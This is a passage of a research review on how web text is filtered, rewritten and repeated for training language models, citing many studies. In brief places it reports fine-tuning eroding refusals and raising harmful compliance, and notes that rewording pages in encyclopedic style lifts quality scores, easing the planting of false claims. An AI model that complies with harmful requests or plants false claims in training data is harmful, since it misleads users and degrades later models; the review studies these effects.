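There seems to be no direct replication by another group yet. The closest follow-up concerns Moltbook, a forum where AI agents write the posts. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on about 232,000 of these posts. Its score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell from 36.6% to between 18.7% and 23.1%, depending on how heavily they trained it. The same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to about 21%, so machine authorship alone doesn't explain the drop. Random guessing scores about 23% on this test, so both kinds of text reduced the model to roughly chance. Brach and colleagues did not test edited prose, so it is unclear whether the forum posts or the fine-tuning itself caused the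 drop.

### Why finished models are easily damaged

Assistant models get many of their skills from post-training, and further next-token training can undo those gains. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on new knowledge mainly harmed skills that post-training had improved, such as mathematics and following instructions. Skills the models already had after pretraining barely changed. The more a skill had improved in post-training, the more it declined, with a correlation of about 0.9. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes similar losses in general ability, instruction following and safety when developers train aligned models on one new task after another.

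This offers an alternative explanation for part of the brain rot result. Post-training strengthens the habits of working through a problem step by step and refusing harmful requests. Training on tweets, and to a lesser extent on web pages, may make a model write more like a base model again.

Junk posts left Llama with a lower long-context score than control posts at every learning rate tested, but the gap depended heavily on the rate, which sets the size of each training update. At ten times the usual rate, even control posts cut the score to 40.3, and junk cut it to 11.6. At a tenth of the usual rate, the scores were 91.9 and 87.6, though Xing and colleagues point out that the model also learned much less about the posts at this lower rate.

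They then tried to repair the junk-trained Llama model with up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, or with up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 followed by instruction tuning. The Alpaca examples worked better, but the best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original on the science questions, 9 points below on long-context tasks and 17.4 points worse on harmful compliance. The researchers conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. A simpler possibility is that Alpaca, a general dataset from 2023, is a poor substitute for the far more extensive post-training that Meta gave Llama 3. Putting the C4-trained model through the same repair would help distinguish between these explanations.

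### Did the model develop a dark personality?

Llama 3 8B's score for psychopathy on a multiple-choice personality test rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on control posts and to 75.7 after training on junk. The 75.7 is the study's most alarming number, but it is also one of the least reliable. Qwen2.5 7B stayed below 3 on every mixture of posts, and Qwen3 4B fell from 21.5 to 2.1 after training on junk. When junk was defined by sensational content, Llama scored 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% junk and 46.1 with 100%.

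The paper defends the test on the grounds that asking a model what it would do in specific situations is better than asking it to describe itself, and that the results are stable when the wording changes. Neither point explains why the scores move up and down like this. A model that has become worse at answering multiple-choice questions could also drift away from its old score without acquiring any trait.

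### Junk in a model's original training

Xing and colleagues accept that the rest of the web may dilute junk when a model is pretrained from scratch, and say they did not set out to simulate that kind of training. Their concern is later updates, which may draw on a narrow set of new sources. They also calculate that social and user-written text makes up about 17% of The Pile. Such text can therefore be a sizeable share of training data, but the figure doesn't show that it is junk.

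Even an update need not resemble their experiment. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trains a model on educational web pages newer than its original data, then applies instruction tuning and preference training. The order of the stages also matters. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers gave a partly trained model 500 million more tokens of ordinary web text before its post-training. The model then kept slightly more of its refusals during preference training than one that had skipped the extra text. Nobody has run the same test with viral tweets.

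### Is popularity a sign of bad text?

Xing and colleagues recommend screening out posts with high engagement, whereas some other developers favor popular text. Kaplan and colleagues used Reddit points as a rough sign that a page was useful. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a system that learns from social-media reactions, counting a repost as nine points, a reply as four and a like as one. Both methods depend on popularity indicating something about the writing.

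A post's popularity often reveals more about its writer than about its content. *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning* (2026) explained 82% of the variation in engagement with brands' posts, but features of the content supplied only about 13 of those percentage points, and which brand was posting mattered a great deal. Xing and colleagues similarly say that a badly written post can spread because its author is famous, and give this as their reason for combining popularity with length. Even with that combination, a celebrity's short, popular post counts as junk whatever it contains.

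Engagement also mixes different reasons for responding. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) observes that researchers usually treat it as a single number and rarely examine how logic, emotion, rhetoric and informativeness each relate to it. A clear explanation and an insult can both get 500 reactions, and a filter based on the count would treat them alike.

Xing and colleagues warn against extending their result to other platforms, such as Reddit, where posts can contain long arguments and explanations. The form of the text matters too. Developers of the open model Olmo 3 made a dataset called Reddit-to-Flashcards, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that adding it to web text improved scores on multiple-choice questions and some programming tasks but lowered mathematics scores somewhat.

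## How do developers choose and rewrite web text, and what does it gain?

A rule against viral posts would be one small step in a long process. Developers discard most of the text that a web crawl collects, and some have a language model rewrite part of what remains. Controlled experiments show that filtering and rewriting raise models' scores on exam-style tests, sometimes by a lot. But the usual filters do not check whether a page is true, and they favour some people's writing over others'.

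### What happens to 100 tokens of web text

Mohri and colleagues at Stanford University reran several published filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, which holds 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023. The table shows how many of every 100 tokens each filter keeps when applied to the same raw text.

| Filter applied to the raw text | Tokens remaining from 100 |
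|---|---|
| English pages only | 28.2 |
| Repetition rule only | 45.3 |
| Common-words rule only | 50.4 |
| All the RefinedWeb rules | 13 |
| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | 2.1 |

The last two rows reproduce the steps used to build RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, two open training datasets. If the first three filters rejected pages independently, only about 6 in 100 tokens would pass all three. The RefinedWeb rules include those three filters and several more, yet 13 in 100 tokens pass, so the filters must often reject the same pages. A page in Polish, for example, would probably fail both the English filter and the check for common English words.

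Removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier then cuts the 13 tokens to 2.1. The published DCLM-Baseline dataset keeps even less, 3.8 trillion tokens or 1.6% of the pool. One likely reason is that the 2.1 figure comes from a small random sample, which seldom includes two copies of the same page and so has fewer duplicates to remove.

### Extracting and cleaning the text

A web page arrives as code, with the article surrounded by menus, cookie notices and advertisements. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made plain-text version, but in *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found that it kept too much of the menu text. They got a better model by training on text from a separate extraction tool.

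*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference by holding the model and training procedure fixed and varying only the data. Better extraction raised the average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. C4 and RedPajama both used the ready-made text, so part of the advantage of newer datasets comes from better extraction rather than from choosing better writing.

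Next, a small classifier estimates how likely a page is to be in English, and FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65. On the Stanford sample, an English filter alone removed more text than either the repetition rule or the common-words rule.

Rules on repetition, length and punctuation then remove text that is probably not prose. Penedo and colleagues tested such rules one at a time by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of the same crawl. One rule, taken from C4, drops every line that does not end in a punctuation mark. It raised scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending for a short passage, more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. C4's other rules together did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7%.

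### Removing duplicates can make the data worse

Developers cannot compare every page with every other page, so many use a shortcut called MinHash. It condenses each page into a list of numbers, and similar pages tend to share some of them. Penedo and colleagues broke each page into overlapping five-word sequences, computed 112 numbers from these, and arranged the numbers in 14 groups of eight. Two pages counted as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any group. The chance of catching a pair is

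P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

where s is the number of five-word sequences that both pages contain, divided by the number that appear in either. The chance is about 5% when s is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75, and over 99.9% when it is 0.9. The method therefore catches near-copies and mostly leaves alone pages that share a few passages.

Penedo and colleagues expected that removing more duplicates would produce a better model. They worked through 96 web crawls from different dates, starting with the newest, and deleted any page that also appeared in a newer crawl. This removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result hardly improved.

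To find out why, they trained one model on the 10% of a 2013 crawl that had survived and another on the deleted 90%, after removing duplicates within the 90%. The deleted text produced the better model. The surviving pages contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, plausibly because useful pages stay online for years and so reappear in later crawls, while much of what appears only once is spam that soon vanished.

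Removing duplicates only within each crawl left 20 trillion tokens and worked much better, even though a page that stayed online could then appear in the training data dozens of times. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing texts with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small groups of copies can do harm.

### How a quality classifier learns what is good

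The steps so far mostly remove broken or repeated text. A quality classifier ranks readable pages by how much they resemble a set of good examples.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. They trained a simple statistical model on 240 million words of good examples, drawn equally from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 240 million words of bad examples, chosen at random from Common Crawl. The model learned to tell the two sets apart by their words and short phrases, with 91.7% accuracy. A new page's quality score is its estimated probability of belonging with the good examples.

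The results therefore depend on the examples, and developers' choices have changed over time. DCLM's classifier uses OpenHermes, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, and ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a mixture of instruction data, real teaching materials, model-written textbook passages and web pages that a model had scored highly.

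The scores used to filter FineWeb-Edu originate from a language model. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes how Llama 3 70B rates a sample of pages for educational value from 0 to 5. A far smaller model, with 110 million parameters, learns to predict those scores and then rates the whole collection, because running a large model on trillions of tokens would cost too much. Filtering with a typical cut-off of 3 reduced FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

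### What selection gains on exams

Li, Fang and colleagues compared several classifiers by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens chosen by each. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the classifier. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over chance was nearly twice as large with the best classifier as with the worst. A very simple classifier did best when trained on well-chosen examples, and human ratings of quality were little help in finding useful text.

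A model of the same size trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the resulting dataset scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% after training with 6.6 times as much computation. The two models differ in more than their data, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the first, but it suggests that selection can greatly reduce the computation needed to reach a similar score at this size. It doesn't show whether selection still helps with far more computation.

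An experiment at Google found smaller and less even gains. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens from The Pile, C4 or FineWeb. They compared random selection with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and a new method.

The new method first groups similar documents into a tree of clusters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then scores up to 100 passages from a cluster. If the average is high, the method keeps the whole cluster, and if it is low, the method discards it. Otherwise, it repeats the test on the smaller clusters inside it, so the model has to read less than 10% of the text. The researchers tried the method with FineWeb-Edu's scoring instructions and with more general ones. The table shows the average percentage change in score compared with random selection.

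| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu classifier | Clusters, educational scoring | Clusters, general scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | +11.0 | +14.0 | +10.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | +1.1 | +7.5 | +10.7 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | −0.6 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | −0.1 | +3.4 | +3.9 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 0.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
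| PIQA (practical physical problems) | −0.5 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | −0.6 | +0.9 | +1.7 |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 11% would turn a score of 40 into 44.4. The FineWeb-Edu classifier helped with school science and hardly anything else. Across the eight benchmarks, three datasets and three model sizes, it beat random selection in only 32 of 72 comparisons, while the cluster method with general scoring did so in 64.

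Busa-Fekete and colleagues caution that the two methods used scores from different models, Gemini and Llama, so the better results may come from the better judge rather than the clusters. They add that the weak MMLU result does not contradict Penedo and colleagues, who reported dramatic improvements from FineWeb-Edu on MMLU and ARC with a different model and a different amount of training. The C4 results are harder to interpret because C4 contains only 173 billion tokens, so any substantial filtering would have meant training on some text more than once.

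Training on text that a model rates as educational improves answers to science questions most. With either version of the new method, the gain was under 2% on SIQA, which bears on judgment because it asks about people's motives and reactions in ordinary situations.

### Mixing in books and papers

After filtering web text, developers decide how much of it to combine with books, research papers, code and conversations. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) found that well-filtered web text without duplicates could match curated collections, although many had assumed that curated sources were essential. The comparison used models of 1 and 3 billion parameters trained on 27 and 60 billion tokens. RefinedWeb matched the curated collections even though it left out common high-quality sources found in The Pile.

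Li, Fang and colleagues later found, similarly, that RefinedWeb gave the best results among four older datasets, ahead of two that added sources such as Wikipedia. But the datasets also differed in how their developers had extracted and cleaned the web text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding those sources. Falcon's developers still mixed in some curated text. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) lists 3.5 trillion tokens, 84% from web text and 16% from curated sources.

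Filtering with a classifier also unintentionally changes the mix of subjects in the training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas and found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave science some of the highest scores. A cut-off of 3 or 4 therefore raises the share of some subjects and lowers that of others, which may help explain the uneven results in Google's experiment.

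### Better exam scores, worse prediction of good text

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that when a classifier selects pages that resemble good examples, training a model on those pages often doesn't make it better at predicting the examples, although one would expect it to. Their paper is *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*.

They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective portions of RedPajama-V2, a large web collection, and repeated this with different sets of good examples. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as selection became stricter. But for most sets of good examples, the model's loss on those examples first fell and then rose. With two of the sets, strict selection left the model worse at predicting the good examples than a model trained on unfiltered text.

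The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. For a page x, an ideal classifier's score would be

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of finding such a page among the good examples and in the raw web text. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the good examples and 1% of the web. Its score is 0.67. Another kind makes up only 1% of the good examples but 0.1% of the web, so it scores 0.91 and ranks higher, although it is less typical of the good examples. The classifier rewards distance from ordinary web text as well as similarity to the good set.

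Selecting text by score in effect filters the good examples too. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one set of good examples into ten parts by score. As selection became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest. The top part also most resembled the science questions, which explains how exam accuracy could rise while models got worse at predicting the whole set.

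They then tested whether training directly on the good examples would work better if there were enough of them. They built a large "good" set by selecting the top 20% of the web text, used it to train a second classifier, and selected the top 1%. A model trained on the large set scored 50.1%, and one trained on the second selection scored 53.8%. Developers may therefore raise scores more by running a second round of selection than by collecting more text like the good examples.

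Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a stricter test of quality. They argue that if one dataset is cleaner than another, a model with limited training should learn more about the dirtier dataset from the cleaner one than from the dirtier one itself. Text with fewer scrambled documents mostly passed this test, but text that the classifier ranked higher did not. They conclude that these classifiers mainly align training data with the usual evaluations. Most of their experiments used small models and a single science test, so the result may not fully hold for larger models. Still, it shows that higher exam scores are poor evidence that a filter has found better writing in general.

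### Well-written falsehoods pass

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the GPT-3 classifier gives reliable news sources higher scores. They used it to score 9,900 articles from outlets with a good record of accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no detectable difference between the two sets of scores. The accuracy ratings apply to outlets, not single articles, so some articles from unreliable outlets were probably accurate. But a classifier that measured accuracy should still have scored the reliable outlets higher overall.

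The classifier also matched other human standards poorly. Its scores on 12,100 essays from an English-language exam had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay topic predicted the scores far better than the marks did. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, it scored non-fiction and novels higher than poetry and plays.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier responds strongly to style, even though its training scores came from a large model that could mark down an obvious hoax. When they had a model reword 100,000 web pages to look like Wikipedia while keeping the information the same, the classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two related classifiers, built for Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, rose by more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the reworded pages passed a cut-off that the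 originals had clearly failed.

The large model's own scores may be too high. Three people rated each of 100 pages by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewording, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. Even so, an encyclopedic tone can evidently raise a page's score without adding educational content, which also helps anyone who wants to plant a false claim.

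### Whose writing the filters remove

To find out whose writing the GPT-3 classifier scores highest, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to get higher scores. Scores had a correlation of 0.27 with local house prices, 0.30 with the share of adults who had a degree, and −0.30 with the share of people living in rural areas.

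Each factor had a small effect once the researchers allowed for the others. Doubling house prices was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points.

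The study used a reconstruction of OpenAI's classifier and did not train language models on the results, so it shows the filter's preference but not how that preference affected GPT-3. The preference does match the sources of the good examples, such as professional journalists, Wikipedia editors and published authors, who are not representative of English speakers as a whole.

Filters for hateful or sexual text have their own biases. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four such filters and three guardrails, which are models that check what a chatbot receives or writes. They compared sentences that mentioned different groups, counting only those that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The table shows the percentage of these sentences that each of three systems flagged.

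| Group mentioned | Sexual word list (filter) | Llama Guard (guardrail) | Qwen3Guard (guardrail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 21.5 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 38.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 19.4 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 30.1 | 56.5 |

The percentages would be far lower for all web sentences, because the comparison excludes sentences that passed all four filters. They also don't measure how many of the flags were mistakes. For example, the word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, but a classifier trained on abusive Reddit posts flagged only 0.4%. Many of these sentences may come from pornography or sex advertisements. If so, the list works as its developers intended, but it also removes much of what the data contain about a region.

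Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The figure is rough, since Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also disagreed with each other about 15% of the time. The sentences they wanted to keep included medical information, such as a description of how a doctor examines a wart.

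### Rewriting pages and writing new ones

Filtering can only select from existing pages, so developers also use synthetic data. The best-known early case is phi-1, a Microsoft model for writing Python code with 1.3 billion parameters. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar and colleagues (2023) describe training it on about 6 billion tokens of web code selected for educational value and about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder, an open model with about 12 times as many parameters.

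A smaller model, with 350 million parameters, solved 12.2% of the problems when trained on unfiltered code, 17.7% when trained on the selected code, and 20.1% when the researchers added the synthetic textbooks. The full-sized model improved most, from 29% to 50.6%, after a short final stage of training on synthetic exercises. Those exercises had much the same format as the test, so the gain partly reflects practice on similar problems.

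Rewriting existing pages is more cautious, because the facts come from the page and the model supplies only the wording. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset (Su et al., 2025) contains 6.3 trillion tokens, about 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. To make the synthetic text, a model reworded low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia and turned high-scoring pages into questions and answers, condensed passages and lists of facts.

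Among models with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, the one that used the best part of Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than the one that used DCLM's data. Su and colleagues also combined several classifiers and relaxed some older filtering rules, so rewriting accounts for only part of the gain. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU but by only 0.5 on average across ten tasks.

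Rewriting a page does not correct its errors, so most planted claims survived rewriting in the tests by Graf and colleagues. A uniform style could also make it harder for a model to separate truth from error. If a chain email and a medical review are both rewritten as encyclopedia articles, their style no longer shows which is more likely to be wrong. Exam scores might not reveal this problem.

### Does training on synthetic text lead to collapse?

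As models write more of the web, later models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) simulated an extreme version of this with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process.

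Without any of the original articles in the training data, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. With 10% of the original articles kept in every round, performance fell only slightly.

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 100 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 100 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those documents can't learn about the disease, and neither can any model after it. Real models also make errors, which later models copy.

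Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the result depends on throwing the old data away. They trained small language models on children's stories and let each generation write more. The models got worse with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but not when they were added to the originals and all the earlier synthetic stories.

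They could also prove the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If c is the error from training once on real data, then after n generations

error with replacement = n × c

error with accumulation ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × c

After ten generations, the first error is 10c and the second is at most 1.55c. The second never exceeds about 1.64c, no matter how many generations follow. Each new batch has less effect because it is added to a growing dataset that always includes the real data.

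Developers are closer to the second case, since old crawls remain available and all the text in DCLM-Pool predates 2023. But these experiments used tiny models, and the proof covers a far simpler kind of model. An archive from before 2023 also contains no human writing about later events. To cover those events, developers still have to find pages that people wrote, and none of the classifiers described above was built to do that.

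## Is filtering still needed when computing power is plentiful?

Comparisons of filters usually give every model the same amount of computation, and under that limit it makes sense to train on the best pages. But DCLM's filters keep only about 2 tokens in every 100, and a developer with enough computing power could train on those tokens many times. A model learns less from each repetition, so eventually it may learn more from the rejected pages. Small experiments suggest that large models do reach a lower loss on unfiltered text. For a whole web archive, however, this might take about 2,000 times as much computation as the largest current training runs, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean fewer false beliefs.

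### When the best text runs out

The effect showed up early in models that match images with captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) applied a popular filter that kept the best-matching 10% of 128 million image-caption pairs from Common Crawl. When training covered 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million pairs, training on the unfiltered collection worked better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times.

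Goyal and colleagues conclude that how strictly to filter depends on the computing budget. A model learns more from good examples at first, but they lose value as it repeats them. A larger, lower-quality collection loses value more slowly, so it can become the better choice when training runs long enough. The researchers caution that this reversal might come much later if there were more data to filter.

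Language models show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compares training on the top 1% of a text collection, ranked by quality, with training on the next 9%. After 30 billion tokens, the top 1% gave a worse loss (2.80 versus 2.33) because the model had repeated the smaller set too often. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) also found that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on many tasks, but suggested a different reason, that the filtering had over-optimized a proxy for quality.

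Better training methods can allow a model to learn from more repetitions of good text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with the larger RefinedWeb-filtered dataset, from which DCLM-Baseline keeps the top 10% of documents. Ten passes over the smaller set beat one pass over the larger set at several computing budgets, provided that the researchers increased weight decay. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages the model from memorising documents.

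Repetition still lowered scores. A model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens, averaged 55.0 on 22 tasks when none of its DCLM text was repeated. When it was trained on a tenth as much text repeated ten times, it averaged 48.9, or 52.3 with double the weight decay. Fang and colleagues expect repeating a small dataset many times to work less well than using a larger one when data are much scarcer than computation, because a developer could then repeat the larger set a couple of times too.

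*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise finds that repeating data past a certain point is counterproductive, and that computation is then better used on a larger model. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), which covers code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, finds that the best number of repeats hardly changes with the share of unique high-quality text. Developers may therefore be able to use a smaller trial model to help set that number.

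### The best loss a dataset allows

Mohri and colleagues compared datasets without limiting the computing budget. For each dataset, they asked how low the loss could go with any model size and any number of training steps. By this standard, a filter is worth using only if training on the pages it keeps can eventually produce a lower loss than training on all the pages.

They drew samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the raw text with five versions made with the filters in the earlier table of 100 tokens. They repeatedly doubled the length of training, tuned the weight decay, and judged the models mainly by their loss on curated text.

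Most of the filtered training sets produced better small models than the raw sample did. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the raw sample. Three easy multiple-choice tests, including SIQA's questions about social situations, showed roughly the same trends, but the results were much noisier.

One objection is that the strictest filter leaves only about 14 million tokens of a 670-million-token sample, which is very little for a large model. The researchers therefore tried a larger DCLM-Baseline set of 100 million tokens, slightly more than the RefinedWeb rules leave. The raw sample and the more lightly filtered versions still performed better when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. This only partly answers the objection, because the raw sample still contained almost seven times as much text.

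### Random strings and shuffled words

Keeping the original sample unchanged and adding bad text to it separates the effects of quality and quantity more cleanly. Mohri and colleagues did this with the random strings and shuffled documents that large models learned to tolerate.

The shuffled text could even help. A model with 330 million parameters reached a lower loss when the researchers added twice as much shuffled text to the 670-million-token sample. The model may have learned which words tend to appear together, since a shuffled article about volcanoes still contains both "magma" and "eruption". Or the extra text may mainly have kept the model from memorising the original sample. Mohri and colleagues consider this possibility for low-quality text in general, and say that if so, synthetic text might be a better choice.

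A follow-up measurement helps explain why the shuffled text did so little harm. The shuffled text's advantage disappeared when the researchers counted only the loss on the first token of each document, which the model predicts before it has any evidence of shuffling. A few words later, it can detect the shuffling and adjust its predictions. A false claim in an otherwise normal article may provide no such evidence.

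### Why a larger model can absorb junk

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle good and bad text with separate parts that don't interact. They prove a version of this for a very simple kind of model that can learn only a limited number of patterns.

Suppose the training text contains six useful patterns and four junk ones, and the model has room for six. It will keep the patterns that reduce its average error most. These tend to be the common ones, so frequent junk can push out a useful but rare pattern, and removing the junk frees that space. A model with room for all ten patterns learns them all, so the junk doesn't push out anything useful.

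The proof assumes that each pattern has its own kind of input. Popular misconceptions break this assumption because the same question has different answers on different pages, and extra capacity cannot make them all correct.

### Junk that resembles useful facts

Random strings look nothing like an encyclopedia article, so they may be unusually easy for a model to learn to ignore. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested junk that was much harder to distinguish from useful text. They trained small models on invented biographies with details such as a person's birth date, university and employer. They then estimated how many bits of this information the models stored per parameter.

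They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk. In most runs, the junk was biographies of people drawn from a separate group of 100 million, which was so large that few of those people appeared even once. In another run, it was many variations on the biographies of only 1,000 people. The table gives approximate results, with the storage figures for runs with junk calculated from the ratios that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

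| Junk added | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful bits stored per parameter | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.0 | 1 |
| None | 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 100 million people | 100 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 0.33 | 24 |
| 100 million people | 600 | 0.67 | 48 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 0.77 | 80 |
| 1,000 people, repeated | 100 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 100 million people, useful text labelled | 100 | 0.5 | 8 |
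| 100 million people, useful text labelled | 300 | 1.0 | 24 |

When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the varied junk cut the amount the model stored by a factor of 20. Longer training made up much of the loss, as it did in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues. But even after 1,000 appearances of each fact, the model stored less than 40% as much as a model that had seen the same facts equally often without junk.

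The junk seems to have made the useful facts harder to learn. It probably did not use up the models' memory, because the models learned almost nothing about the people described in it. Highly repetitive junk did no damage, which suggests that the harm depends on how many unfamiliar facts the junk contains as well as on how much junk there is.

Marking each useful biography with a special token reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting a site's name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of its pages. The model learned without being told which label went with facts worth learning. Like the toxicity labels described earlier, this gives developers an alternative to deleting poor pages, although real websites are less uniformly good or bad than these biographies.

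### How much computation would no filter need?

Mohri and colleagues define the crossing point as the amount of training at which a model trained on the raw sample beats a model of the same size trained on the RefinedWeb version, no matter how long the second model trains. The table shows roughly when a 1-billion-parameter model reached it.

| Size of raw sample | Passes over the sample | Total training tokens |
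|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion |

A sample 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training before raw text produced better models than filtered text. This makes sense because the filtered version grows along with the raw one and takes longer to exhaust. At 80 million parameters, raw text eventually overtook filtered text on the smallest sample but not on the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes over the data to reach that point.

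The researchers used these trends to estimate the crossing point for all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool. They measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, with the usual approximation

computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

One estimate of the crossing point assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from the model DeepSeek V4, and the other assumed four passes over the pool. Both came out near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the highest cited estimate for an existing model's pretraining, which is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cited forecast has training runs reaching 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, a tenth of the compute needed to reach the crossing point.

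The two estimates agree on the total, but by the formula above, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained on the pool about 42 times, and the second implies one with about 170 trillion parameters trained on it four times. The largest model in the experiments had 7 billion parameters.

The extrapolation to 10³⁰ FLOP is extremely long. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the crossing on the largest sample took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a billionth of that. Some of the crossing points behind the trend are also projections, from runs that stopped before raw text overtook filtered text. The close fit of the trend lines shows that the small experiments are consistent with one another, but not that the pattern continues so far. The estimate does support the researchers' more modest conclusion that filtering still matters when computation is the bottleneck, as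 it is for developers today.

Duplicates add another uncertainty, because larger samples of the web contain more of them. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as much of the crawl. In *InfoLaw* (2026), removing near-duplicates from 15 trillion English tokens of Common Crawl left 3.7 trillion. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that their samples probably contained far fewer duplicates than the full archive, but don't expect this to change their general conclusions. If much of the archive is duplicate text, the crossing point could be closer than they estimate.

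### Small experiments can rank filters wrongly

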